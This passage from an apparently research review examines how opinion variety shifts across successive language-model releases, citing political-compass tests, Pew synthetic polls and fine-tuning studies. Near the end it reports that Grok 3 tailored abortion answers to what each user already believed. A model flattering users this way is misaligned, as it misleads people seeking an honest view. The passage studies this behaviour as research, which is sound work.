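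Low temperature can also hide variety that a change of wording would bring out. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Political Compass, an online test of 62 propositions, to eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, each under 300 combinations of language, wording and format. The test places a respondent on an economic and a social axis, both running from −10 to +10. They split the variation in a model's position into two parts:

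total variance = average variance within a prompt + variance between the averages of different prompts

For the four largest models, lowering the temperature left the total variance roughly unchanged. Answers to the same prompt varied less, but answers became more sensitive to the prompt's wording. A study that uses one prompt at temperature 0 measures neither kind of variance and may report a model as perfectly consistent.

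The other setting to check is reasoning, the working that many recent models write out before they reply, often by default. Parikh's census included 25 models whose reasoning could be switched off, and 22 of them gave more conventional answers as served, with reasoning on. The census measured this by surprisal, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of an answer's share among all the other models' answers, with a small correction for words that no other model gave. If half of the other models' answers are "oak", then "oak" has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a quarter of the answers has 2 bits. The 25 models averaged 1.54 bits as served, which corresponds to a typical share of about 34 per cent, and 2.10 bits with reasoning off, which corresponds to about 23 per cent.

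Surprisal measures how unusual a model's answers are compared with other models' answers, so it is closer to a measure of how much models differ from each other than of how much one model's answers vary. A model that switched from always saying "gouda" to always saying the more common "cheddar" would score lower, though its own answers would be no less varied. Even so, if an older release has no reasoning mode and its successor reasons by default, part of any convergence between models may come from that default, which users can sometimes switch off.

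Political answers show a similar effect. Debevc and colleagues found that Qwen 3's positions varied less from prompt to prompt in reasoning mode. The standard deviation was typically 0.56 times as large as in non-reasoning mode on the social axis and 0.85 times as large on the economic one. The average economic position also moved 0.33 points to the left. The researchers used the different temperatures that Qwen's developers recommend for the two modes, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

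Reasoning also makes token probabilities harder to interpret. Once a model has written several sentences that lead to "oppose", the next word is almost certain to be "oppose", although another run might have led to "favour". The variety then lies between runs, so the probabilities from a single run don't show it.

### Refusals, forced choices, option order and wording

When a model declines to answer, the researcher has no position to record, and successive releases can differ greatly in how often they decline. In conversations that *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) analyses, Grok 3 took a position in at most 8 per cent of its replies to the first test question, while Grok 4.3 took one for 34 per cent of the users who presented themselves as strongly liberal. Gemma refused every question about access to guns, so it had no distribution of positions on that subject. If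 a researcher discards refusals, 100 attempts might leave eight usable answers from an older release and 34 from its successor. Small samples understate spread, so the successor would appear to express a wider range of opinion even if the two models' positions varied equally when they took one.

Many studies avoid the problem by forcing a choice, which can hide a shift toward neutral answers. Suppose the model that answers 20, 50 and 30 has a successor that answers 5, 80 and 15. The effective number of answers falls from 2.8 to 1.8. If the researcher removes "neither" and the remaining answers keep their proportions, the shares become 40 and 60 for the old model and 25 and 75 for the new one. The effective number then falls only from 2.0 to 1.8, so most of the narrowing is hidden. Forcing a choice can also exaggerate narrowing. If the successor says "oppose" whenever it has to choose, the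 forced version shows only one answer, a result that users would rarely encounter because they can accept "neither".

Letting the model write freely before it picks an option is closer to ordinary use, and may also change the result. When Debevc and colleagues did this with Qwen 3 in its reasoning mode, its position was 1.91 points further left and 1.54 points more libertarian than when they read the option probabilities directly. The comparison used only 12 matching prompts per model. Without reasoning, the shifts were smaller and could have been due to chance.

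The order of the options matters most for weak models. On the Political Compass, a model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores +4.36 on the social axis, well into the authoritarian half. If the researcher varies the order and averages the results, the same model scores in the centre and looks moderate. Its answers also appear to have no spread when the order is fixed, but a great deal when the researcher shuffles the options. A successor that responds to the propositions themselves could therefore appear to have a wider range of opinion than its predecessor in a study with a fixed order, and a narrower one in a study that shuffles.

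Small changes in wording can have large effects on answers, even when the question has no political content. When Parikh asked models to name a gemstone, "diamond" made up 30 per cent of the answers. When he asked a smaller group of 44 models for "a precious stone", "diamond" made up 88 per cent. Assigning a model a role can also affect its answers. Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, had GPT-3.5 play a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and earn a bonus for requesting exactly one less than the other. Across 1,000 sessions, its requests varied more than people's did. Telling it to play as a "rational" or "human" player reduced the variety, although the rules stayed the same.

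Translation has a comparable effect on political tests. Debevc and colleagues measured Political Compass positions in 14 languages and found that changing the language often moved them by 0.5 to 0.8 points. A comparison of two releases is therefore hard to interpret if the questions were worded differently or translated for one of them, even when both versions mean the same thing to a human reader.

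### How much one release moves

The answers of a single release also change over time. To measure this, Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot set-ups the same political questions twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. The set-ups were Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings. Each had to score 40 actions of the last four US administrations from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country.

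Two runs of the same Claude or Gemini model on the same day differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.39 points per action, and two runs of Mistral differed by 0.55. Runs on consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than same-day runs, probably because Vasilyev changed the order of the actions every day. After that, the answers drifted slowly. For every set-up except Mistral's, runs 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points, while two different models asked on the same day differed by 0.67 to 0.88. A half-point difference between two releases asked a few weeks apart would therefore be no larger than the difference between two runs of the same release over that time.

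Some changes were sudden. Opus 5 became markedly more neutral on five of the seven days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. On those days it scored 8 per cent of the actions as zero at the high effort setting and 14 per cent at the maximum, compared with at most 2.5 per cent at other times. The change ended on the day of the release, and its cause is unknown. Vasilyev saw the data before singling out those five days, but comparing all the days before the release with all the days after it still gave statistically significant differences on 11 of 12 measures. A researcher who questioned Opus 5 that week and Opus 5.5 the next might have reported that the new model was more willing to take sides, even though Opus 5 had changed in the same way on release day.

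Mistral's chatbot changed permanently in the middle of the month, when the company moved the account to a new interface. The average distance between its scores and those of the other four set-ups fell from 0.85 to 0.51. The spread between models had narrowed, even though users would have noticed no new release, only some renamed and missing menu options. Vasilyev also cites Cen and colleagues, who queried twelve models almost daily during the 2024 US election season and found abrupt shifts, some of which matched no known update.

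Changes like these may not be common. Parikh compared 41 models' one-word answers from July 2026 with their answers in September and October. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.031 bits, only slightly more than the 0.028 between random halves of the same runs. An average over 41 models could still hide a large, temporary change in one of them.

The same model can also give different results depending on where it is run. Parikh measured a surprisal of 3.57 bits for the final version of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning when he ran it on his own equipment, with its numbers stored at reduced precision, and 1.90 bits when he used it through a commercial service. Researchers often run old open models on their own computers and new ones through a service, and this result suggests that practice alone could produce an apparent narrowing.

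Once a company withdraws a model, outsiders can no longer run any of these checks on it. Researchers have only the answers somebody saved, collected with the prompt wording and settings used at the time. Three of the models in the census, including Claude 3 Haiku, answered only 31 of the 96 prompts, and Parikh attributes such gaps mainly to models leaving the service before he added the other 65 prompts.

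### Why lineage and tier matter

A comparison of all models available in 2024 with all those available in 2026 combines changes within each developer's models and changes in which developers are included. If several companies with cautious models enter the market, the average answer becomes more cautious even if no existing lineage has changed. Following each lineage separately removes this effect.

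Lineages still include models from different tiers, and tier alone can make a large difference. The Gemma 3 models that Debevc and colleagues tested all belong to one generation but range from one billion to 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). With no persona, the smallest model gave left-leaning answers to the economic questions 50 per cent of the time, the rate expected by chance, compared with 71 per cent for the largest.

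Larger models also respond less to the layout of a question. Ahnert and colleagues listed the options in both orders, with and without index letters, and measured how well each model's answers agreed across layouts, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When the models had to pick one option in a fixed format, agreement was 0.18 for models with one to three billion parameters and 0.74 for those with 32 to 70 billion. If a researcher pools answers over several layouts, the larger model will look narrower simply because it reacts less to layout. In Parikh's census, an apparent trend towards more conventional answers across releases was no longer statistically significant once he separated small models from flagships.

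### Human answers age as well

An old poll can make a newer model look less representative than it is. Suppose 60 per cent of the public supported a policy in a 2021 poll and 50 per cent support it now. Measured against that poll, a new model that has learned from recent text and gives support a 50 per cent share will appear to have moved away from the public, while an older model that still gives it 60 per cent will appear perfectly aligned. Old comparison data are common. Ahnert and colleagues used a 2021 poll for questions about social and cultural change, and Parikh compared his models with word-choice data from American undergraduates collected around 2004. The Political Compass has been online since 2001, largely unrevised as far as Debevc and colleagues know, so some of its propositions may no longer divide people as they once did.

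The results of published surveys can also end up in training data, so a newer release may match a well-known poll because it was trained on the findings. Ahnert and colleagues therefore added the 2025 German election, whose results were unlikely to have reached their models. Moon and colleagues used an unpublished survey from 2010. Its results are unlikely to be in the training data, but the shoppers surveyed answered more than a decade before the models were built.

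Measuring whether spread changed between two releases does not require human data. If the effective number of answers falls from 2.8 to 1.8, the range has narrowed, whatever the public thinks. Human data is needed to judge whether the older release was too varied or the newer one is too narrow.

### A minimum design

A comparison of an older release with a newer one should meet at least these conditions:

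1. Both releases come from the same lineage and tier, and the study includes several such pairs from different developers.
2. The researcher questions both releases during the same weeks and through the same service, then repeats the exercise later. The difference between releases has to exceed the difference between two rounds with the same release.
3. Each question appears in several wordings and with the options in both orders, equally often for each release. Four wordings, two orders and 12 fresh conversations for each combination give 96 answers per question. For 50 questions, that is 4,800 conversations per release in each round.
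4. Refusals and neutral replies count as answers. A second version of each question, without a neutral option, tests whether a release that usually stays neutral picks different sides when it has to choose.
5. Both releases answer at their default settings, which is what most users get, and again with reasoning switched off where the service allows it. The researcher also tests whether a requested temperature has any effect.
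6. The results report position and spread separately. Any human reference comes from people who answered the same questions recently, and both releases face the same one.
7. The researcher publishes the full replies with their dates, so that later studies can still use them after the developer has withdrawn the model.

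## Polls of American opinion put to successive models

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asks thousands of people the same multiple-choice questions and publishes how many gave each answer, which makes its polls convenient for comparing models with people. In 2023, researchers compared nine language models with these polls and found that OpenAI's newest model gave a much narrower range of answers than the public. Studies of newer models still find too little variety. However, in several of these studies, researchers told the model which American to imitate, so the results show the range of answers it can give, not the range it gives by default.

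### OpinionQA in 2023

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 15 polls of Pew's American Trends Panel, a standing panel of randomly selected US adults. They took 1,498 questions on topics such as guns, privacy, health and personal relationships, along with the respondents' answers and demographic details. Each poll typically had thousands of respondents. They then calculated the share of people who chose each option, both among the public as a whole and within each of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over.

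The researchers put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Four were base models, as far as the companies' descriptions showed, and the developers had trained the other five further to suit human preferences. The prompt contained only the question and its options, and the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each option's letter. All nine models are several generations old, so these results are not evidence about today's chatbots.

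All nine models matched public opinion less closely than the least typical of the 60 groups did. Most matched it about as closely as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. OpenAI's newest model, text-davinci-003, matched it less closely than the base model davinci. The table gives alignment scores, where 1 is a perfect match, for these two models and the two numbered releases between them.

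| Respondents | davinci (base) | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.697 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.707 | 0.748 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.716 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.708 | 0.761 | 0.711 |

Santurkar and colleagues describe a shift towards liberals, which is right in relative terms, since davinci matched moderates best and text-davinci-003 matched liberals best. But a model that had simply moved left should match liberals better than before, and text-davinci-003 scored lower than davinci for every group, by 0.11 among the very conservative and by 0.05 among liberals. Part of this drop may arise because base models such as davinci tend to answer almost at random, and random answers score well under this formula, as Dominguez-Olmedo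 and colleagues showed.

All five scores rose from text-davinci-001 to text-davinci-002 before falling again. AI21's feedback-trained model scored almost the same as its base models (0.804 among moderates, compared with 0.810 for the base model j1-grande), so feedback training did not have the same effect at AI21 as at OpenAI.

The answers from text-davinci-003 were more concentrated than those from the other models. It typically gave one option a probability above 0.99, which on a question with four options means an effective number of answers of at most about 1.07. To find out whose views these were, the researchers sharpened each political group's real distribution of answers until the most common answer dominated. On contentious topics, the model's answers came close to the sharpened distributions for liberals and moderates, which means it reflected these groups' most common answers but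 not the disagreement within them.

The most widely repeated example was the model's approval of President Biden, at above 99 per cent. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023), a summary for general readers from the university's AI institute, attributes this figure to "newer models". The paper itself singles out only text-davinci-003, calling its behaviour "quite unique" among the nine models.

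Every model poorly matched the opinions of some groups, including people aged 65 and over, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services. OpenAI had reported that almost none of the workers who rated answers for an earlier system were 65 or older, and Santurkar and colleagues suspect that the other groups are also hard to recruit for such work. A shortage of these raters cannot be the whole explanation, because the base models, which were trained without raters, matched these groups poorly too.

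Telling the models whom to imitate helped only a little. The researchers tested 22 groups on 500 contentious questions, identifying the group through an answer to an earlier survey question, a short self-description, or an instruction to pretend to be a member. For each question, they kept whichever method worked best. Most models then matched the group somewhat better, but those that had matched one group better than another by default still did so.

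### Too little variance, a wrong average and stereotyped groups

According to a question-and-answer page from Pew Research Center, later research has found that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones, and understate disagreement. A model can make any one of these errors without the others. Understating disagreement means that answers vary too little. Poor representation of Republicans can make the national average wrong. Stereotyping means getting the differences between groups wrong, which can happen even when the national figures are perfect.

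Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 answered nearly 300 questions from three polls held between January and April 2026. The polls had 6,700, 3,398 and 4,981 participants. Pew's *Methodology* (2026) describes how researchers made a "digital twin" of each one. Each twin was a prompt containing the person's demographic details, voting record and 71 other facts and opinions from an earlier survey, plus a short commentary by GPT-5.1 on what the profile implied. Claude then took the poll as that person, one question at a time, with its earlier answers in view. The simulated percentages differed from the real ones by 12 points on average.

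On abortion, the simulation nearly matched the average answer but understated the variance. Among real adults, 23 per cent said abortion should be legal in all cases, 37 per cent legal in most, 28 per cent illegal in most and 11 per cent illegal in all. The simulated shares were 13, 49, 37 and 0. If the answers are numbered from 1 to 4, the average is 2.27 for people and 2.24 for their twins, but the variance is 0.89 for people and 0.45 for the twins. The effective number of answers is 3.7 for people and 2.7 for the twins. The combined share in favour of legal abortion in all or most cases was 60 per cent in reality and 62 in the simulation, so a report of that figure alone would hide the disappearance of those who wanted a complete ban.

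Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that 47 per cent of questions had at least one option that no simulated respondent chose, although real respondents chose every option at least once. Each poll had thousands of simulated respondents, so chance can hardly explain the missing answers.

The missing answers were often at the ends of the scale. For example, no simulated respondent said that "honest" described President Trump very well. But the simulated respondents were more likely than people to call several of 13 listed national problems "very big", so a general preference for the middle does not fully explain the pattern. They also rarely chose "not sure" when a poll offered it, while people chose it about four times as often.

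In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to simulate 1,271 participants in a 2025 survey of the Baltimore area, giving it each person's profile and answers to 258 questions. They registered its answers to 22 questions from the 2026 survey before anyone had been asked them that year, so the model could not have seen the results in training. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average variance was 0.06 in the simulation, where every resident said they never cycled, and 0.10 among the 1,161 people who later took part.

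Most of these questions were about daily life, not politics, so the lack of variance is not limited to contested opinions. The researchers ran the model at a low temperature, 0.3, which may explain part of the shortfall. They cite earlier work that found the same weakness, including *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024), in which ChatGPT answered as a series of personas.

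A simulated poll can get the average wrong even when its answers are varied enough. According to Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026), 37 per cent of Americans approved of Trump's performance as president in January 2026 and 34 per cent did in April. The simulation gave 46 per cent both times, close to the real figure of 47 per cent from early 2025. If approval counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the variance in April was 0.25 in the simulation and 0.22 in reality, so the model slightly overstated how divided the country was. Out-of-date knowledge is a plausible cause of the wrong average, and a newer release might correct it without giving more varied answers.

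The April simulation produced a stereotype of Republicans as more united behind Trump than they really were. In the simulation, 88 per cent of Republicans and people leaning Republican approved of him, while the real figure was 69 per cent. Among Democrats and people leaning Democratic, approval was 8 per cent in the simulation and 5 per cent in reality. The simulated gap between the parties was therefore 80 points instead of 64.

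The variance of a population's answers is the sum of the variance within groups and the variance between them. Stereotyping lowers the variance within groups and raises the variance between them, so the total may hardly change. Suppose a country has two parties of equal size, and 60 per cent of one and 40 per cent of the other support a policy. A model puts the figures at 95 and 5 per cent. In both cases, national support is 50 per cent and the total variance is 0.25. But party accounts for 4 per cent of the variance in reality and 81 per cent in the model's estimates.

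In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculated how much of the variation in answers each demographic trait explained for ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of social attitudes. They gave four models the demographic details of its participants and compared the models' answers with those of 14,704 people surveyed between 2016 and 2024. In one extreme case, political leaning explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to 67 per cent in the models' answers. The models exaggerated the role of the trait in nearly every combination of question and trait. On the American questions, none of them predicted a person's answer better than a table of the most common answers among people with the same traits.

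Pew found similar exaggerations. In its simulation, 95 per cent of Republicans had a favourable view of Israel (58 per cent in reality), 86 per cent of Democrats thought billionaires were bad for the country (45 per cent), and 97 per cent of Hispanic adults were at least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup (43 per cent). GPT-5.1's commentaries may have encouraged this, since they were meant to spell out what a profile implied. They cannot be the only cause, because Chen and colleagues used none. Exaggerated group differences may also help explain why, in the 2016 election survey that Ahn and colleagues analysed, simulated voters' answers varied almost as much as real voters' even though the model predicted individual answers badly.

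### From one release to the next

Models with similar average errors can be wrong on different questions. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) describes a second run of the January poll, in which GPT-5.1 answered for the same 6,700 participants. The average error was 13.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 11.4 for Opus 4.6. All of GPT-5.1's simulated Americans were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 70 per cent of Opus 4.6's and 69 per cent of real ones. But GPT-5.1 was more accurate on whether most of the country's big issues have clear solutions. 57 per cent of its simulated Americans said yes, compared with 25 per cent of Opus 4.6's and 56 per cent of real ones.

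Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 come from different developers, so the result is evidence of differences between models, not of a trend. If they had been successive versions of the same model, the first question alone would have suggested that the range of opinion had collapsed completely, while the second would have suggested a move back towards public opinion.

Most of the other recent American studies have the same limitation. Bafna and colleagues registered predictions from GPT-4.1 only. Chen and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, and Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, so the models within each family differ in tier as well as version. Their finding that the most capable models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest one is about tiers. The davinci series is the only series of models that these American studies followed through several releases.

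A Lithuanian study comes closer to the comparison needed. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) compared successive models from ten product lines, using 68 questions from a work survey that 263 employees had answered. They gave each model the profiles of 100 of these employees and scored how closely the simulated sample resembled the human one. The newest release scored lower than an earlier one in five of the lines and higher in none, counting only differences too large for chance to explain. The newest models included Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

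This is evidence that newer releases don't automatically become better stand-ins for people, but only weak evidence that they have become narrower. Only a quarter of the score measures how similar the answer distributions are. The rest depends on matters such as how answers to different questions correlate, so a release could lose points even if its answers varied as much as before. The score is also imprecise at this sample size, since a second group of 100 real employees scored below the best models. Findings about attitudes to work in Lithuania may also not apply to opinions on abortion in the United States.

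Greater size is probably not what holds newer models back. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) covers 85 small models that have the same design and were trained on the same body of web text, but with different amounts of computation. Models trained with more computation simulated opinion better, although the improvement was less reliable for populations that are poorly represented in English web text. Applying this result to models of commercial scale is an extrapolation.

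Post-training is a more likely obstacle. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compares three base models with their post-trained versions on economic questions from Pew's panel. The base models were consistently better at answering in place of respondents, while the post-trained versions were generally better at directly stating the percentage of people who would choose each answer.

### Fine-tuning on survey answers

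Training a model on real survey answers restores much of the missing variance, even with little data. Bafna and colleagues fine-tuned one version of GPT-4.1 on answers from the 2024 Baltimore survey and another on answers from 2025. For each version, they used 85 people's answers for training and another 15 people's for checking. On the 22 questions from 2026, the average variance rose from 0.06 to 0.09 in both versions, close to the 0.10 among human respondents. Ten of those questions had also appeared in the 2024 survey, so the version trained on 2025 answers is the better test of whether the gain carries over to new questions. The gain did carry over, at least within this survey of one city and its surrounding county.

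A model can match the variance of people's answers without matching their distribution. Before fine-tuning, the simulated answers differed from people's by a statistically significant amount on 20 of the 22 questions. After fine-tuning, they did so on 21 questions for one version and all 22 for the other. The untuned model had 85 per cent of residents walking a few times a week, when the true figure was 16 per cent, and fine-tuning barely narrowed the gap. Both tuned versions were less accurate than the untuned model on how many neighbours people know by name.

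The tuned models also reproduced only roughly the pattern of which questions divide people most. When the researchers ranked the questions by how much the answers varied, the correlation between the model's ranking and the human one rose from 0.31 to about 0.44, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation between two random halves of the human sample was 0.92. The models seem to have learned mostly to vary their answers more, and much less about which questions divide people. This fits what Ahn and colleagues found in another fine-tuned GPT-4.1, whose answers became almost as spread out as people's while its predictions about individuals got worse.

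How much fine-tuning helps on new questions depends on how similar they are to the training questions. The small Llama model that Jo fine-tuned on 70 per cent of the OpinionQA questions came almost as close to the public on the held-back questions as on its training questions. But Pew often asks long series of similar questions, such as whether each of a dozen phrases describes the president, and a random split can put some of a series in the training set and the rest in the test set. Across different topics, the benefit depended on how closely the topics were related, as politics and trust in institutions are. One side effect was that a version trained to match answers given on the game show *Family Feud* became worse at creative writing.

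Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, tested the transfer more strictly, though with the World Values Survey rather than American polls. They fine-tuned three open models on some questions and populations and tested them on others. On new questions, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's answers and people's answers from 0.34 to 0.20 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only from 0.25 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

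A second stage of training then taught the model how answers shift when one trait changes, for instance from rural to urban, and the others stay the same. Many pairs of groups share such a shift, so the model can apply what it learns from large groups to small ones. The divergence fell further, to 0.18 for Qwen and 0.21 for Llama. This measure combines the position and spread of answers, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from a closer match in spread.

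In a separate test on five surveys, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models on a small sample of people's answers to the question they wanted to predict. After ordinary fine-tuning, the average Wasserstein distance from the full survey was between 0.12 and 0.14, depending on the model. Using the small sample itself as the prediction, without a model, gave an average distance of 0.135.

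## Political tests repeated across versions

Researchers have repeated political tests across model releases more often than they have repeated opinion polls. Most want to know whether a developer's models have moved left or right, so they report an average score, which does not show how much a model's answers vary. The evidence on range comes mainly from studies that also reported how much the scores varied between runs, which political roles a model could play, or how often it declined to take a side.

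### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues (2024), in *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?*, gave the Political Compass test to the March 2023 versions of both models. Each model took the test 100 times with no role and 100 times in each of four political roles. The four possible answers ranged from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with no neutral option. The table gives the average scores, with standard deviations in brackets. Negative scores are left-wing on the economic axis and libertarian on the social one.

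| Role | Economic, GPT-3.5 | Economic, GPT-4 | Social, GPT-3.5 | Social, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6.59 (0.78) | −5.40 (0.43) | −6.07 (0.73) | −4.73 (0.34) |
| Libertarian left | −6.34 (1.30) | −6.11 (0.26) | −6.47 (1.10) | −5.51 (0.29) |
| Libertarian right | 2.06 (1.09) | 1.78 (0.96) | 1.88 (0.99) | −3.02 (0.80) |
| Authoritarian left | −7.10 (1.25) | −6.37 (0.65) | −2.95 (1.65) | 2.21 (0.72) |
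| Authoritarian right | 2.80 (1.60) | 3.06 (0.72) | 3.84 (1.00) | 4.86 (0.42) |

When assigned no role, GPT-4 scored a little over a point closer to the centre on each 20-point axis, though still well inside the libertarian-left quadrant. The difference is statistically significant, but Weber and colleagues call it negligible.

The models differed much more when given roles. GPT-4 landed in the correct quadrant for all four roles. GPT-3.5 scored as an authoritarian when told to be a right-wing libertarian, and as a libertarian when told to be a left-wing authoritarian. The paper counts the authoritarian-right role as a third failure, but the scores it reports for that role are in the correct quadrant. When joined up on the map, the four role averages enclose about 25 square points for GPT-3.5 and 66 for GPT-4, out of 400 for the whole map. By this rough measure, the range of positions the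 model could reach more than doubled, while its default position barely moved.

GPT-4's scores varied less from run to run than GPT-3.5's, both with no role and within every role. This looks like a loss of within-model spread, but it may partly reflect GPT-4's milder answers. Across all runs, GPT-3.5 chose one of the two "strongly" answers 31 per cent of the time and GPT-4 only 3 per cent. Switching between "agree" and "disagree" moves a score less than switching between the two "strongly" answers, so GPT-4's scores could have varied less even if it changed sides just as often. Each score also adds up 62 answers, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. Measuring within-model spread properly would require knowing how often each model gave each answer to each proposition.

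GPT-4 was also more capable than GPT-3.5, and OpenAI sold it by subscription while GPT-3.5 was free. The two models therefore differed in tier as well as release, and GPT-4's wider reach may come from following instructions better. *Political Plasticity* (Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues, 2026) uses "political plasticity" to mean a model's capacity to adapt its political answers, and treats this as separate from the model's bias.

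### A drift to the right that could be a drift to neutrality

Members of the same team later compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026), using dated version identifiers to show which release gave which answers. The newer models leaned less to the left, though their answers to personality tests still resembled those of progressives. According to a lay summary in Statistics Views, models could also convincingly imitate political perspectives when told to, so the move towards the centre did not remove that ability.

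Liu, Panwang and Gu (2025), in *“Turning right”?*, ran the Political Compass more than 3,000 times and found a similar shift between versions of ChatGPT. The newer versions stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant but scored further right. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT's Political Views Are Shifting Right, a New Analysis Finds* reports that this happened in newer versions of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the shift is less likely to come from comparing different model tiers. With so many runs, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

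*Changing Tunes* is the most useful of these studies for the question of range. It tested frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks, using 200 questions on 12 political topics, based on real changes in regulation. The models mostly stayed neutral, but their answers drifted slightly to the right, often when a new version came out. Over time, the models also hedged more and expressed less certainty.

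These two trends could be the same. Suppose a model gives left-leaning answers 30 per cent of the time, neutral ones 60 per cent and right-leaning ones 10 per cent. If left counts as −1 and right as +1, its average is −0.20. For its successor, the shares are 10, 85 and 5 per cent, and the average is −0.05. A study of averages would report a shift to the right, although right-leaning answers have become half as common. The effective number of answers has fallen from 2.5 to 1.7. When a series of models starts on the left, greater neutrality and a real move to the right both raise the average, so distinguishing them requires the share of each type of answer.

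Testing models more often does not show how they change over time if researchers then pool the results. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen and colleagues (2025) questioned 12 models almost daily, but they mostly combined answers from different dates and left changes in political leaning as an open question.

In voting-advice tests, a change in model size can easily look like a change of opinion. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat compares a voter's answers to policy statements with the parties' positions. Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera (2024), in *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models*, found that larger open models such as Llama 3 70B tended to agree more with left-leaning parties, while smaller ones often stayed neutral, especially in English. *Large Means Left* (2025) reports that the left lean was again strongest in larger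 models on the Wahl-O-Mat for a recent Bundestag election.

### How much of the map personas can reach

Having a model play four roles shows only whether it can reach each quadrant. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) mapped the reachable range in far more detail by having seven open models take the Political Compass as each of 200,000 invented people. The descriptions gave details such as job, background and interests, and in the first experiment they included no political label. The researchers calculated how much of the map each model's scores covered.

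Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters covered between 14 and 35 per cent of the range of possible scores, and the largest, with 70 billion or more, covered up to 49 per cent. Version updates had only a limited effect on the spread of scores. This is evidence against a general narrowing of the range models can reach between releases, though only for a few older open models. The results also suggest that much of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 came from its greater capability rather than its later release.

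In a second experiment, the researchers added an explicit ideology to every description. Telling the models to be right-wing authoritarians moved all seven in the intended direction on both axes. Telling them to be left-wing libertarians moved three of the four smallest models to the right on the economic axis, while all the models with at least 70 billion parameters moved as intended. Models that already lean left have less room to move further, which may explain why the right-wing instruction usually had the larger effect, but not why some small models moved right.

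Real people would probably not fill the whole map either, because only someone who gives strong and consistent answers throughout the test can reach its far corners. A coverage of 49 per cent therefore does not mean that half of all political opinion is missing. Bernardelle and colleagues point out that the personas are not a sample of any population. Coverage also doesn't measure how often a model lands in each area, so two models could cover the same share of the map even if one placed nearly all of its personas in a small part of it.

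### Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 on abortion

Timoneda's *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* tested Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July without telling either model to play a role. Scripted users revealed their views on abortion during small talk, asked "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Each model had 50 such conversations with each type of user. GPT-5.5 scored the answers from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

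When Grok 3 took a position, its answers averaged 9.24 for strongly liberal users and 1.90 for moderately conservative ones. For Grok 4.3 the averages were 4.41 and 3.58, so the gap shrank from 7.3 points to 0.8. An ordinary bias score would not have shown this change, because the overall averages are similar, at 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3 if refusals count as 5.

The averages rest on few answers, because Grok 3 usually declined to take a position until the user pressed a second time. When pressed that second time, it took a position with 23 strongly liberal users and 29 moderately liberal ones. With strongly conservative users it took a position only twice in total, and both answers scored 0. Timoneda did not preregister the comparison. It includes only one round of questions per release, so day-to-day drift could account for some of the difference, but the swing of nearly five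 points among strongly liberal users is large.

For liberal users, this mainly shows less tailoring to the user rather than a narrower range of opinion. Grok 3 told people on both sides roughly what they already thought, so its answers varied across users, but no single user saw that variety. Grok 4.3 gives a strongly liberal user an answer near the middle, which exposes them to a view different from their own, even though strongly pro-choice answers have largely disappeared from the pooled responses.

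Grok 4.3 still tailored some of its answers, though. Its answers to strongly conservative users averaged 0.83, still close to what such users believe. It also tailored its answers on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, a question with no political stakes, more than any of the five other systems in the study. The new release could therefore still adapt to users, but it had stopped moving towards one side on abortion.

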